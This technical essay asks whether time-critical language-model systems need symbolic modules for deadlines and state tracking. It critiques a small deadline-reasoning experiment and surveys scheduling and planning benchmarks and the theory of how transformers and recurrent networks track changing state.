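# Do time-critical AI systems need symbolic modules? State tracking and constraint checking inside and outside the model

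## What counts as a time-critical task, and what a hybrid system is

A time-critical task is one in which a correct action loses its value, or does harm, if it comes too late. Engineers have long built computers for such tasks. The program in a pacemaker or an anti-lock brake, for example, must always respond within a fixed time. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, are now taking on time-critical tasks too. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) describes automated laboratories where a model plans and runs experiments that continue while it works out its answer, and cites a reaction that has to stop after 35 seconds.

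A language model's basic design has no component that measures time, so one response is to pair the model with software that does. A symbolic module is software, such as ordinary code, a solver or a logic checker, that applies fixed rules to explicit facts. A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system joins a neural network to a symbolic module. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) allows the symbolic part to be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. A line of code that compares two times and a theorem prover therefore both qualify, although they differ greatly in how much computation they need and what they can guarantee.

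Consider a chemical spill. An alert reports it, and a crew must be on site within 20 minutes of the alert. The example comes from Marín (2025), in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs*, who considers symbolic modules indispensable for such work. In Marín's test question the alert is already 25 minutes old, and the right answer to whether the crew can still meet the protocol is no. The general rule is short. Let $\tau$ be the minutes since the alert and $d$ the minutes the crew needs to drive. The crew can arrive in time as long as

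$$\tau + d \leq 20.$$

With a 12-minute drive, the crew has to leave by minute 8. The alert is the anchor, the event that starts the period. If the tank had been leaking for ten minutes before anyone raised the alert, the rule as worded would still give the crew the full 20 minutes.

### How a language model writes, and why it has no clock

A language model continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. In the basic procedure, a 200-token answer takes 200 runs of the network.

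The network receives information about each token's position in the sequence. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) points out that position gives the order of tokens but not elapsed time, the clock time since some reference event. Token 501 may follow token 500 by a fiftieth of a second, or by three days if the user left and came back.

Counting tokens doesn't help much either, because generation speed varies with the machine. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a provider's network connection and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Nothing in the text indicates which speed applies. Models have learned from their training data how long people take to do things, and they seem to rely on that knowledge when asked about their own speed. OpenAI's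 GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had run for 10 minutes.

Many current models generate reasoning tokens before they answer, which let them break a problem into steps and try alternatives. These tokens take time to produce, like any others. OpenAI says a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. At 50 tokens a second, 300 reasoning tokens take 6 seconds and 20,000 take nearly 7 minutes, a third of the spill crew's 20 minutes. At 10 tokens a second, 20,000 would take longer than the crew has. Developers can lower the reasoning effort, with some loss of quality on hard problems, but they can't always turn reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, rejects requests that set reasoning effort to "none".

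Whether the delay matters depends on how the environment changes while the model thinks. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), most training for reasoning uses environments that stand still until the model acts. Traffic, unlike a half-written program, keeps moving in the meantime. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced test environments that keep changing while the model thinks, and it measures time in tokens so that results do not depend on hardware. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it cannot show whether a given system would finish within a 20-minute limit, because converting tokens to minutes requires knowing the machine and its load.

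### Three abilities that "handling time" runs together

Saying that an AI system can handle time can mean that it knows how much time has passed, that it can work out what follows from stated times, or that it answers soon enough. In the spill case, a dispatcher needs to know that the alert is 9 minutes old, work out that a crew with a 12-minute drive will arrive at minute 21, and do so while another crew could still arrive in time. A system can have any one of these abilities without the other two.

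Language models can have the elapsed time and still make little use of it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether models decide to use their tools as people would, given how much time had passed. In one variant, the message stated the gap directly ("2 minutes passed"), so the model did not have to calculate it. For most models, agreement with people did not rise, and the few that improved gained at most 4%.

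In one experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the durations of various laboratory steps and a cutoff, and left it to infer that no further step would fit. When the model reasoned first, the losses from asking to continue when it should have accepted the sample fell by more than three quarters. So it could draw the right conclusion from stated times. In a separate trial, the system allowed 2.1 seconds for a decision on a sample of optical fibre. The reasoning model correctly chose to accept the sample, but it answered too late and the system rejected the sample by default. The model also had no internal measure of how long it was taking.

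A small model can respond quickly and still fail at a time-critical task. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3 as a coach for a simulated driver approaching a stop sign. The smallest, with one billion parameters, never took more than 186 milliseconds in 300 timing runs. Its prompt spelled out, in metres and metres per second, when to warn the driver and when to brake, but it still failed to give correct instructions, and the car did not stop at the sign.

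These gaps need different fixes. A clock reading in the prompt gives the model the elapsed time and a calculator gives it correct sums, but neither makes a slow model faster.

### Deadlines and rules

A deadline is hard if a late result is useless or causes damage, and soft if the result only loses value as the delay grows. Specialists in real-time computing often reserve "hard" for deadlines where one miss means the whole system has failed, and use "firm" where a late result is worthless but the system survives. Barazandeh and colleagues use "hard" more loosely, for any step where a late answer is unusable and a preset action runs in its place. Whether the 20-minute spill deadline is hard depends on why someone chose that limit. It is hard if vapour will reach a school by then, because an answer at minute 21 would be disastrously late, but soft if 20 minutes is a service target, because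 an answer at minute 21 would be poor but still much better than one at minute 40.

The fallback action is the preset action that a system takes when no valid answer arrives in time. In the laboratory, it is to reject the sample; in the driving coach, it is something like emergency braking or pulling over. A fallback is usually cautious, and that caution can be wasteful, as it was when the laboratory system threw away a good fibre sample.

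Rules about time come in two kinds. An ordering constraint concerns sequence only, such as "confirm identity before opening the record". A clock constraint names an amount of time, and the 20-minute limit is one. Either can become a specification, a rule in a formal language that a program can check. Vannieuwenhuyze, Mimouni and Du Mouza (2026), in *Temporal Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, give a standard example from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events:

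$$G(\text{req} \rightarrow F\,\text{ack})$$

$G$ means "at every moment" and $F$ means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires that an acknowledgement follow every request. It puts no limit on the wait. An acknowledgement next year would satisfy it. For the spill the formula needs a number, which timed versions of the notation attach to the $F$:

$$G(\text{alert} \rightarrow F_{[0,20]}\,\text{on site})$$

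A monitor is a program that reads events as they occur and reports whether a specification holds, is broken or is still undecided. A monitor for the untimed rule can never report a violation when a request goes unanswered, because the acknowledgement might still come later. The timed rule is permanently broken once minute 20 has passed without a crew on site, but a report at that point may come too late to be useful. Suppose the only available crew has a 12-minute drive and is still in the station at minute 9. A monitor that reads only events will report the rule as undecided for another 11 minutes, although the driving time already shows that the crew cannot arrive by minute 20.

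Enforcement goes further and stops or changes an action that would break the specification. If a model proposes sending a crew that is 25 minutes away, the enforcement code can block the order or substitute a nearer crew. Omissions are harder to handle because there is no action to block. For these, the system needs a fallback action with its own trigger, such as calling a second crew if nobody has left by minute 5.

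All of this requires state tracking, which means keeping a correct record of a situation as events change it. For the spill, the record might run from "alert received" through "crew assigned" and "crew departed" to "crew on site". A decision usually needs both this record and the elapsed time, which are separate inputs. Siavoshian and colleagues stress that the same recorded state can require different actions at different elapsed times. For example, a crew that has been assigned but has not yet departed is normal at minute 2 but alarming at minute 8.

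### Ways of joining the parts

In one common arrangement, the model calls a solver. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a problem into a formal language and a deterministic solver draws the conclusion. Any error message goes back to the model for another attempt. For the spill, the model would turn the alert and the duty roster into a set of inequalities, and the solver would find which crews can arrive by minute 20. The solver's inference is sound, but that guarantees little about the final answer, because the steps before and after it still depend on the model. *Position* (2026), which argues for tighter integration, reports that in practice the model can answer without calling the solver, mistranslate the problem, or ignore a result that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give.

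Code can instead check what the model produces. In LLM-Modulo, a planning framework, the model proposes plans and outside verifiers test them. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) distinguishes checks on the input before the model runs, checks on the output afterwards, and checks that save time by running alongside the model. Dates and numbers are well suited to these checks because code can compare them exactly. *Position* recommends that every output be required to pass the checker, which means the model can't skip or overrule it. The checker can still give the wrong result if the numbers it uses are wrong. If the model misreads the time of the alert as 14:10 when it was 14:00, and the checker takes that time from the model, it will wrongly approve an arrival at 14:25.

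A third possibility is for code to hold the state and the model to read it. In the driving coach, a program tracks the car's position and speed, the steering and the direction of the driver's head, and writes the current values into the prompt at each call, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct them from a long history. Code can supply elapsed time in the same way. The model then has correct facts but can still draw the wrong conclusion from them, as the smallest Llama did. Siavoshian and colleagues, who built a special input channel for elapsed time, write that if the only question is whether a stored item has passed its expiry time, a controller outside the model should do the comparison instead.

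Finally, developers can build constraints into the network itself. One method, which Chiatti and colleagues describe, turns a logical rule into a smooth numerical penalty, so that training pushes the network away from breaking the rule. Signal temporal logic, a notation for continuous quantities such as speed or temperature, suits this method because it gives the margin between a quantity and its safety limit, whereas ordinary logic gives only true or false. The penalty makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. A stricter method adds a final layer that gives zero probability to any output that would break the rule, and developers already use this to make language models produce text in a required format. Guaranteeing the format of an arrival time is much easier than guaranteeing that the crew will arrive by then, because their arrival depends on the clock and the road, and the layer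 has no access to either.

Real systems mix these arrangements. The driving coach takes its facts from code and its advice from the model. Separate code times the model's answer and switches to the fallback if it takes longer than a set limit, 250 milliseconds by default.

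## The argument that language models need symbolic modules to handle deadlines

Marín argued in November 2025 that nobody should rely on a language model alone to handle deadlines, because its design lacks the parts needed for the job. His experiment, which put eight questions to small models, can't support such a strong claim. Larger models have since done much better on harder questions about time, although they still make mistakes when many constraints interact.

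### From discrete tokens to an "unacceptable risk"

The argument begins with Marín's conclusion that a sequence of tokens cannot naturally represent how much time has passed, because tokens are discrete and time is continuous. He contrasts this with animal brains, where cells in the hippocampus and other circuits track intervals through continuously changing activity.

Marín also bases his argument on how language models are trained. They learn by predicting the next token of existing text, which rewards them for continuing it in the usual way. Text about an emergency usually recommends a response and less often says it is too late for one. So he expects models to learn to recommend action without first checking whether there is still time. He also expects any skill they do acquire at checking to depend on familiar wording, whereas a model that had really learned to compare elapsed time with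 a limit could do so in any phrasing.

He infers from this that a reliable system needs an internal state that represents time continuously, a constraint check separate from the language processing, and the ability to combine known relations such as "before" and "during" in new ways (compositional reasoning). He writes that using current models for time-critical work outside a hybrid system is an "unacceptable risk".

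Language models' use of discrete tokens to represent time doesn't show that they can't handle deadlines. Ordinary code also stores time as discrete digits, and it can correctly compute that 25 minutes is more than 20. The symbolic modules that Marín recommends are discrete too. The comparison with brains doesn't favour these modules either, since a brain is a neural system that keeps time without a separate logic checker. Marín's point about training is more plausible, and his experiment is more directly relevant to it.

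### Eight questions and eight models

Marín wrote eight yes/no questions about deadlines in emergency response, medicine, trading and project management. The window for action was still open in four of them and had closed in the other four. The chemical spill is a closed case, because the alert was 25 minutes old and the limit was 20 minutes. In one of the open cases, a stroke patient must receive a drug within 30 minutes of the first symptoms, which began 25 minutes ago. Every question stated both the limit and the elapsed time, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

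He lists the eight models as having 2.8 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Five are transformers, the design behind most language models, which gives the network direct access to every earlier token. Mamba and RWKV instead carry forward a summary of the text and update it at each token, and Jamba mixes the two designs. One prompt format was conversational, and software searched the reply flexibly for a yes or a no. The other was structured, with a prompt that required a yes or a no and software that used stricter rules to extract it.

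Marín also fine-tuned (further trained) five of the models on 200 examples he generated from templates. Half of the examples had open windows and half had closed ones, and each showed the arithmetic step by step. He measured the effect with the structured format. A dash in the table marks a score he does not report.

| Model | Design | Conversational format | Structured format | Structured, after fine-tuning |
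|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | transformer | 100% | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | transformer | 100% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | transformer | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | transformer | – | 25% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | transformer | – | 62.5% | 75% |
| Mamba 2.8B | state carried forward | 45.5% | – | – |
| Jamba 1.5 mini 7B | mixed | 0% | – | – |
| RWKV-6 3B | state carried forward | 0% | – | – |

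Three models answered every conversational question correctly, but their scores fell by 25 to 62.5 points when the format changed. Marín takes this as evidence that they had matched phrases rather than compared times. He reports that Jamba and RWKV answered yes to every question. Fine-tuning improved four of the five models but made Phi-3 worse. He suspects the training settings were too aggressive for such a small model and erased some of what it had learned before.

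### What the scores can support

The test has only eight questions, so Qwen's fall from 100% to 62.5% is a difference of three answers. The 95% confidence interval for five correct answers out of eight is roughly 31% to 86%, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 68%. The models also generated their replies with some randomness, so a second run might have given different scores. The three models together fell from 24 correct answers out of 24 to 14, which is probably too large a drop for chance alone. But Marín makes this comparison only for models that started with perfect scores, which could not have gone up.

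The drop may have little to do with how well the models handle time. Because the wording and the extraction rules changed together, a model could have compared the times correctly and still been marked wrong for putting its answer in the wrong form. Marín also capped replies at 200 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose score fell the furthest, writes out its reasoning before it answers and may have run out of room. Varying the wording while keeping the extraction rules fixed would have separated these explanations.

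Some of the scores don't fit the design. A model that says yes to all eight questions gets the four open windows right and scores 50%, but Marín reports 0% for both Jamba and RWKV. To score zero, they would have had to say no to every open window or give replies that the software couldn't read. If the replies were unreadable, the supposed bias towards action, which is his main evidence about training, may partly be an extraction fault. Mamba's 45.5% is impossible with eight questions asked once each, and so is its reported 41% accuracy on the four closed windows. Eleven runs of each question could produce both figures, but he mentions no repeats.

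The answer key is also flawed, because Marín counts a window as open whenever the elapsed time is below the limit, regardless of how long the action takes. The stroke patient has 5 minutes left. If the hospital needs 10 minutes to prepare the drug, the right answer is no, but a model that accounted for the preparation time would be marked wrong.

The results are also weak evidence against his view that models need a continuous state. Mamba, Jamba and RWKV all carry a state of continuous values, and they scored lowest. The evidence is weak because that state advances with each token, not with each second, and the models probably differ in their training too. Still, all three pure transformers in the conversational test scored 100%, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that architecture did not predict performance.

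Marín contradicts himself on fine-tuning. He writes in his abstract that next-token prediction cannot reliably teach the skill, even with targeted fine-tuning, but later writes that his results show the skill is learnable. Fine-tuning of this sort is a form of next-token prediction, and it helped four of the five models, although the five models' combined score rose only from 21 to 26 correct answers out of 40.

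Such gains may not carry over to other questions either. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on questions about time. Average accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on new questions from the same dataset. On a different dataset that supposedly tested the same ability, the change ranged from −3.2 to +1.1 points. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, so the comparison with Marín is loose. But the result supports his suspicion that small models learn the form of a task more readily than the reasoning behind it.

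Marín acknowledges several of these limits. He recommends 50 to 100 scenarios for a better test, and says that models with more than 70 billion parameters might behave differently. He also did not build the hybrid he recommends, so the experiment can't show that a symbolic module would have raised the scores. It does show that some small models give unreliable answers to simple deadline questions, at least when the prompt and the scoring change. That is a good reason to test a model before using it, but it doesn't establish a limit on language models in general.

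### Larger models scheduling from a conversation

The tests that cover larger models use scheduling and planning problems instead of Marín's questions. These problems require a search through many possibilities, and a model could fail at that search but still compare 25 with 20 correctly every time.

*TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 problems in which a model must work out the best schedule for a three-task project from a conversation between two people. The conversation mentions how long each task takes, which tasks must wait for others, when each person is available and what breaks they need. Half the projects fit within a day and involve clock times and time zones, and the other half take up to a week. A program generated each problem and found its answer by exhaustive search, and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the problem into a realistic dialogue. Five people each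 solved ten problems from the dialogues alone, and their answers matched the program's on all 50.

The table lists selected overall accuracies for models that answered directly, models prompted to think step by step, and models with a trained reasoning mode. Random guessing would score about 9%.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompt | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.83% | 4.50% | – |
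| Qwen3 8B | 7.00% | 10.67% | 32.11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.00% | 18.50% | 56.39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.17% | 57.67% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 71.37% |
| o4-mini | – | – | 81.39% |

The Qwen3 rows matter most for Marín's argument. The same 14-billion-parameter network scores 6% when it answers directly and 56% when it reasons first. It has the same architecture and predicts one token at a time in both cases, so neither can explain the 6%. A model that must answer at once cannot work through the constraints first.

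But Ding and colleagues set no deadline for answering, and they found that right answers tended to come with longer outputs than wrong ones. A dispatcher who has to cut the reasoning short might therefore lose much of the gain.

The best models did well when one task simply followed another, but less well when two people could work at the same time. They also had trouble with time zones. o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 86% on the week-long projects but 76% on the one-day projects, which depend more on time zones and clock times. The gap only suggests that these make the problems harder, because one-day problems also have more possible answers (24, compared with 7 for week-long problems).

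### Planning as the constraints multiply

A three-task project is small. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens as the number of constraints grows. Its software adds ordering constraints to puzzles such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. These constraints require that a condition always hold, hold at some point, or hold before or after another. None of them involve clock time.

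In one puzzle, an agent has to reach a red ball in a set of rooms, and the shortest plan takes 4 actions. The software then adds the constraints that a green door stay locked, that the agent visit room 1, and that a purple box be in room 3 at some time after that visit. These raise the minimum to 14 actions. A symbolic planner computes the minimums, and a checker runs each model's plan to see whether it obeys every constraint.

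On the block-stacking puzzles, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of problems with one constraint. The figure fell to 30% with three constraints, 26% with five, 10% with seven and 0% with ten. GPT-5 also did worse as the constraints increased. Models without a reasoning mode typically failed to produce even a valid plan when there was more than one constraint.

The 0% is for shortest plans, so a valid plan with one wasted move would count as a failure. A spill crew could use a slightly roundabout plan if it still got them there in time. But most models also failed to find a valid plan of any length for most problems with ten constraints. Formatting might explain the results in Marín's experiment, but it can't explain o3's decline here, because o3's block-stacking plans followed the required format at every level for which Mantenoglou and colleagues report compliance. Plan length could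 explain part of the decline, because each added constraint tends to lengthen the plan and give the model more steps to get wrong. Some of the errors came from losing track of the situation.

Here a symbolic module has a clear advantage. The planner found a shortest plan for every problem in the test, and the software generated and checked problems about ten times faster than the models solved them. However, the planner received each problem in a formal language, while the models read it in English, so a hybrid system could still mistranslate the problem.

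### Newer models in 2026

Marín suggested testing all thirteen relations of Allen's interval algebra, a standard list of the ways two periods of time can relate, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,200 questions. A simple question might be whether A comes after B, given that A comes after C and B happens during C. The hardest involved 16 events. A model received credit only if its answer and every step it wrote down were correct.

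DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 17.42%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 83.00% and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 79.83%. The result from a 7-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to what larger ones can do. All the models did worse as the questions got harder, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling to 75.50% at the hardest level. In another 22% of cases at that level, it gave the right answer after at least one faulty step, so 97.5% of its final answers were right. The faulty steps may not matter to a dispatcher who needs only the right answer, but they could mislead an engineer who relies on the written reasoning to check the model.

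*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of Marín's wording test on recent models. It used templates to describe the same standard scheduling problems, including nurse rosters and factory timetables, in different words. Thirteen models had to write out complete schedules without tools, and software checked the schedules against the constraints. On 470 matched problems, the share of valid schedules from GPT-5.5, the best model, fell from 84.0% with plain descriptions to 61.5% when the order of the constraints, the subject matter and the phrasing all varied. The average across all thirteen models fell from 26.1% to 21.5%.

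So larger models are also sensitive to wording, and Sharma and Sharma's results support Marín on this better than his own data do. The cause is less clear. Changing only the order of the constraints left GPT-5.5's rate of violations the same on at least three-quarters of the problems, though it affected several weaker models. The problems are also far larger than a single deadline, with average constraint counts ranging from about 30 in one group of nurse rosters to 740 in one group of project schedules. Sharma and Sharma used the models' default settings and did not test whether longer reasoning would reduce the effect. They tested GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026, but not OpenAI's later GPT-6 models.

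## How a neural network keeps track of a changing situation

Mantenoglou and colleagues found that some plans in their puzzles failed because the models lost track of the situation. Dispatchers face the same problem because each message changes the record, such as when a crew leaves, two crews exchange trucks, or someone opens a valve. A network can reread all the messages, carry forward a summary that it updates with each one, or write out the current state as text. Theorists have proved limits on what the first two methods can track, but checking a deadline needs so little tracking that these limits hardly affect it.

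### Rereading the past or carrying a state forward

A transformer keeps track of a situation by looking back at earlier tokens. For every token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, a key that works like a label and a value that holds content. When a new token arrives, the layer computes a query, scores it against all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. To find when crew 2 last reported, the query has to match the keys of crew 2's reports and favour the latest one. The layer keeps every key and value, so its store grows with every token.

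A recurrent layer instead keeps a state of fixed size. It updates the state at each token and then can no longer access that token. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that after 32,000 tokens a standard attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model holds 512 MiB of data, while their recurrent layer holds 1.05 MiB at any length. The drawback is weaker recall. When they trained small networks to look up one entry in a list of zeros and ones, the transformer stayed close to perfect, while the recurrent network was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%.

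Their recurrent layer is a version of Gated DeltaNet, which Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models also use. It updates its state by the rule

$$S_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top.$$

$S_{t-1}$ is the state, a table of numbers, before token $t$, and $S_t$ is the state after it. The key $k_t$ picks out the entry that the token concerns, and $v_t$ is the content to write there. The expression in brackets, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged, removes a share $\beta_t$ of whatever the state already holds under that key. The last term writes the new content with the same strength $\beta_t$. The gate $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, scales the whole state so that old content can fade. The network computes $k_t$, $v_t$, $\beta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ anew for each token.

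Suppose one entry holds the minute of crew 2's last report, which is 3, and a new report arrives at minute 9. With $\alpha = 1$, setting $\beta = 1$ replaces the 3 with 9. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the entry unchanged, which is the right result for tokens unrelated to crew 2. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ changes the entry to 6, which is not the time of either report.

### Why negative eigenvalues matter

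Now suppose the log reads "valve toggled" each time someone turns the valve, without giving its new position. The valve started shut, so it is open after an odd number of toggles and shut after an even number. Theorists call this task parity. Take a single entry $s$ in the state, with $\alpha = 1$ and no new content to write ($v = 0$). The rule shrinks to

$$s_t = (1 - \beta)\, s_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the first token sets $s$ to 1, meaning shut. If each toggle has $\beta = 2$, it multiplies $s$ by −1, so successive toggles change $s$ to −1 (open), back to 1 (shut), then to −1 again. Every other token has $\beta = 0$ and leaves $s$ unchanged, so this one number is enough to track the state through a log of any length.

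The original design restricts $\beta$ to between 0 and 1, so the multiplier $1 - \beta$ also lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying by it can preserve, shrink or erase the entry, but not change its sign. Writing new content doesn't help, because identical toggle messages write identical content, and each one moves the entry closer to that content instead of switching it back and forth.

The multiplier $1 - \beta$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix in the brackets, meaning the factor by which the matrix scales vectors in one particular direction. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that linear recurrent networks of this type cannot solve parity if all their eigenvalues are positive. Doubling $\beta$ so that it can reach 2 allows negative eigenvalues. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), this change lets a single layer of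 DeltaNet, the same design without the fading gate, track both parity and exchanges of two items, although other tasks still take several layers.

The exchange works in the same way. Merrill and colleagues take a key that points at the difference between two entries, $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, for which the matrix comes out as

$$\beta = 1:\ \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \beta = 2:\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

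If crew 1 has truck 7 and crew 2 has truck 9, the matrix on the right swaps their trucks, while the one on the left gives both crews truck 8.

The proof about parity assumes exact multiplication, but computers round, so it has a gap in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives an example with $\beta = 1$ and rounding to two decimal places, in which the same update turns the state (0.12, 0.15) into (0.11, 0.16) and then back again. In exact arithmetic, applying the update a second time would change nothing, so the alternation comes entirely from rounding errors. A network can use this alternation to tell odd counts from even ones.

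### Four levels of state tracking

The same paper sorts tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty, each matching one kind of program statement. In the table, "yes" means that some setting of the network's parameters gives the right answer at every input length, though training may not find that setting.

| Level | Line of code | Dispatch example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
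| Write once | `let x = 4` | The alert came at 14:00 | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite | `x = 2` | Crew 2's latest report came at 14:09 | Some tasks at limited precision, all in an idealised model | Yes |
| Update from own value | `x = x + 5` | Someone toggled the valve | In the idealised model | Some with β up to 1, all with β up to 2 |
| Swap | `x, y = y, x` | Crews 1 and 2 exchanged trucks | No, if a standard conjecture holds | Yes, with β up to 2 |

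The idealised transformer attends only to the tokens that match best, and it uses more digits of precision as the input grows. This lets one attention layer find the latest report in a log of any length. A real transformer gives every earlier token some weight, so a single recent report becomes harder to isolate as the log gets longer.

The second and third levels differ in the effect of repeating an event. Writing 14:09 into an entry twice has the same effect as writing it once, but every toggle of a valve changes its state. A task belongs to the first two levels if repeating any event, or any series of events, eventually stops making a difference. Formulas in linear temporal logic can describe exactly these tasks. An ordering constraint such as "confirm identity before opening the record" can be written as such a formula, so checking it never requires more than overwriting.

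### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The conjecture in the table concerns two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹. Both are defined in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates a signal passes through from input to output, so it measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at any input length, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. NC¹ circuits use simpler gates, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps. Circuits in both classes must also stay reasonably small. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) places parity in TC⁰. Tracking five objects through a series of shuffles is complete for NC¹, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that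 class.

A circuit that tracks exchanges by combining neighbouring ones in pairs needs more depth as the log grows. It can reduce 1,000 exchanges among five trucks to 500 rearrangements, then 250, and reach a single rearrangement after ten rounds, while 2,000 exchanges take eleven. A transformer has the same number of layers whatever the length of its input, and theorists have shown that everything it can compute in one pass lies in TC⁰. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved, no transformer can track the trucks in a single pass through an arbitrarily long log. This doesn't settle whether a particular model with dozens of layers can track 20 exchanges, or even 200.

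Some recurrent networks have this limit too. Mamba, for example, updates each number in its state independently of the others. Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* that one layer of this kind, even in a more flexible form than Mamba's, can track a set of reversible changes only if their order doesn't matter. Stacking layers lets a network track more kinds of changes in theory, but the multi-layer networks they trained often failed to learn to do so. Older recurrent designs, which apply a non-linear function at every step, can track the shuffled objects, but Mishra and colleagues point out that they are slow to train because they have to process each training sequence one token at a time.

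None of this explains why Mamba, Jamba and RWKV scored low on Marín's deadline questions, because those questions gave both times explicitly and the models had nothing to track.

### Written-out reasoning as state

A model that reasons in text gets around the fixed depth because it makes another pass through all its layers for each token it writes. It can write "open" after the first toggle, "shut" after the second, and so on. Each step then requires only the last line, which records the current state, and the next event.

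Writing a line for each event takes time in proportion to the number of events. If each line takes 10 tokens, 1,000 events take 10,000 tokens, or 200 seconds at 50 tokens a second. A model that writes each line as the event arrives has only 10 tokens left to write when the question comes, but it then has to rely on its earlier lines.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested how well such notes work. They asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to move log files into an archive without touching any locked file. The first message listed every lock. After some of the model's commands, a background process toggled the lock on a random file and announced which file had changed, but not whether it was now locked. The complete history stayed in the prompt, so the model could always work out the current state.

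When Qwen3-8B answered directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with between 1.4% and 2.3% when it reasoned before each command. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt barely changed these rates in eight-turn episodes, but in sixteen-turn episodes it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

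Outdated notes can also cause errors. Mouseli and Moayedi picked 75 moments at which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then announced a toggle that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times when it had its notes and 10 times when it didn't. With both notes and fresh reasoning, it still did so 21 times. In all 21 cases the file had also changed state earlier, and the model seems to have confused one toggle with another. In a rerun, numbering the announcements cut such errors from 26 to 13.

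In a test that bears directly on hybrid systems, they gave the model an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before its command, much as a program that holds the state would. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the share of attempts that broke the rule fell from 49% to 32%, compared with 6% when the model did its own reasoning. The number of violations rose from 21 to 32 in 400 prompts because the model attempted more moves. The result shows that correct facts in the prompt aren't enough to prevent violations, but it doesn't show how a model would perform with both the table and reasoning, since the table replaced the reasoning in this comparison.

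The same weakness explains most of the errors that Qwen3-8B made in full episodes without reasoning. Of its 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file that was last described as "locked" and whose lock nobody had toggled since. A state tracker would not have prevented those 106 errors, because there was no change to track, but code that refused to move locked files would have prevented all of them.

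### What trained models manage

The four levels are the basis of a benchmark, StateBench, from the same researchers. Each problem gives starting values for up to 16 variables, then between 8 and 64,000 assignments, and asks for the final values. The researchers generate a sequence containing swaps, then derive the three easier versions from it. For the overwriting level, for instance, they replace each swap with the values it would have copied. The versions therefore have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same positions.

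They first trained networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on longer ones. Gated DeltaNet handled the first three levels perfectly up to 64,000 assignments, even in the version with only positive eigenvalues. Both versions learned swaps at the training lengths. The version with negative eigenvalues kept working up to about ten times those lengths, while the other began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded them. Transformers did worse than theory allows. They learned to write once and to overwrite at the training lengths but could not do so reliably on longer sequences, and they never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths.

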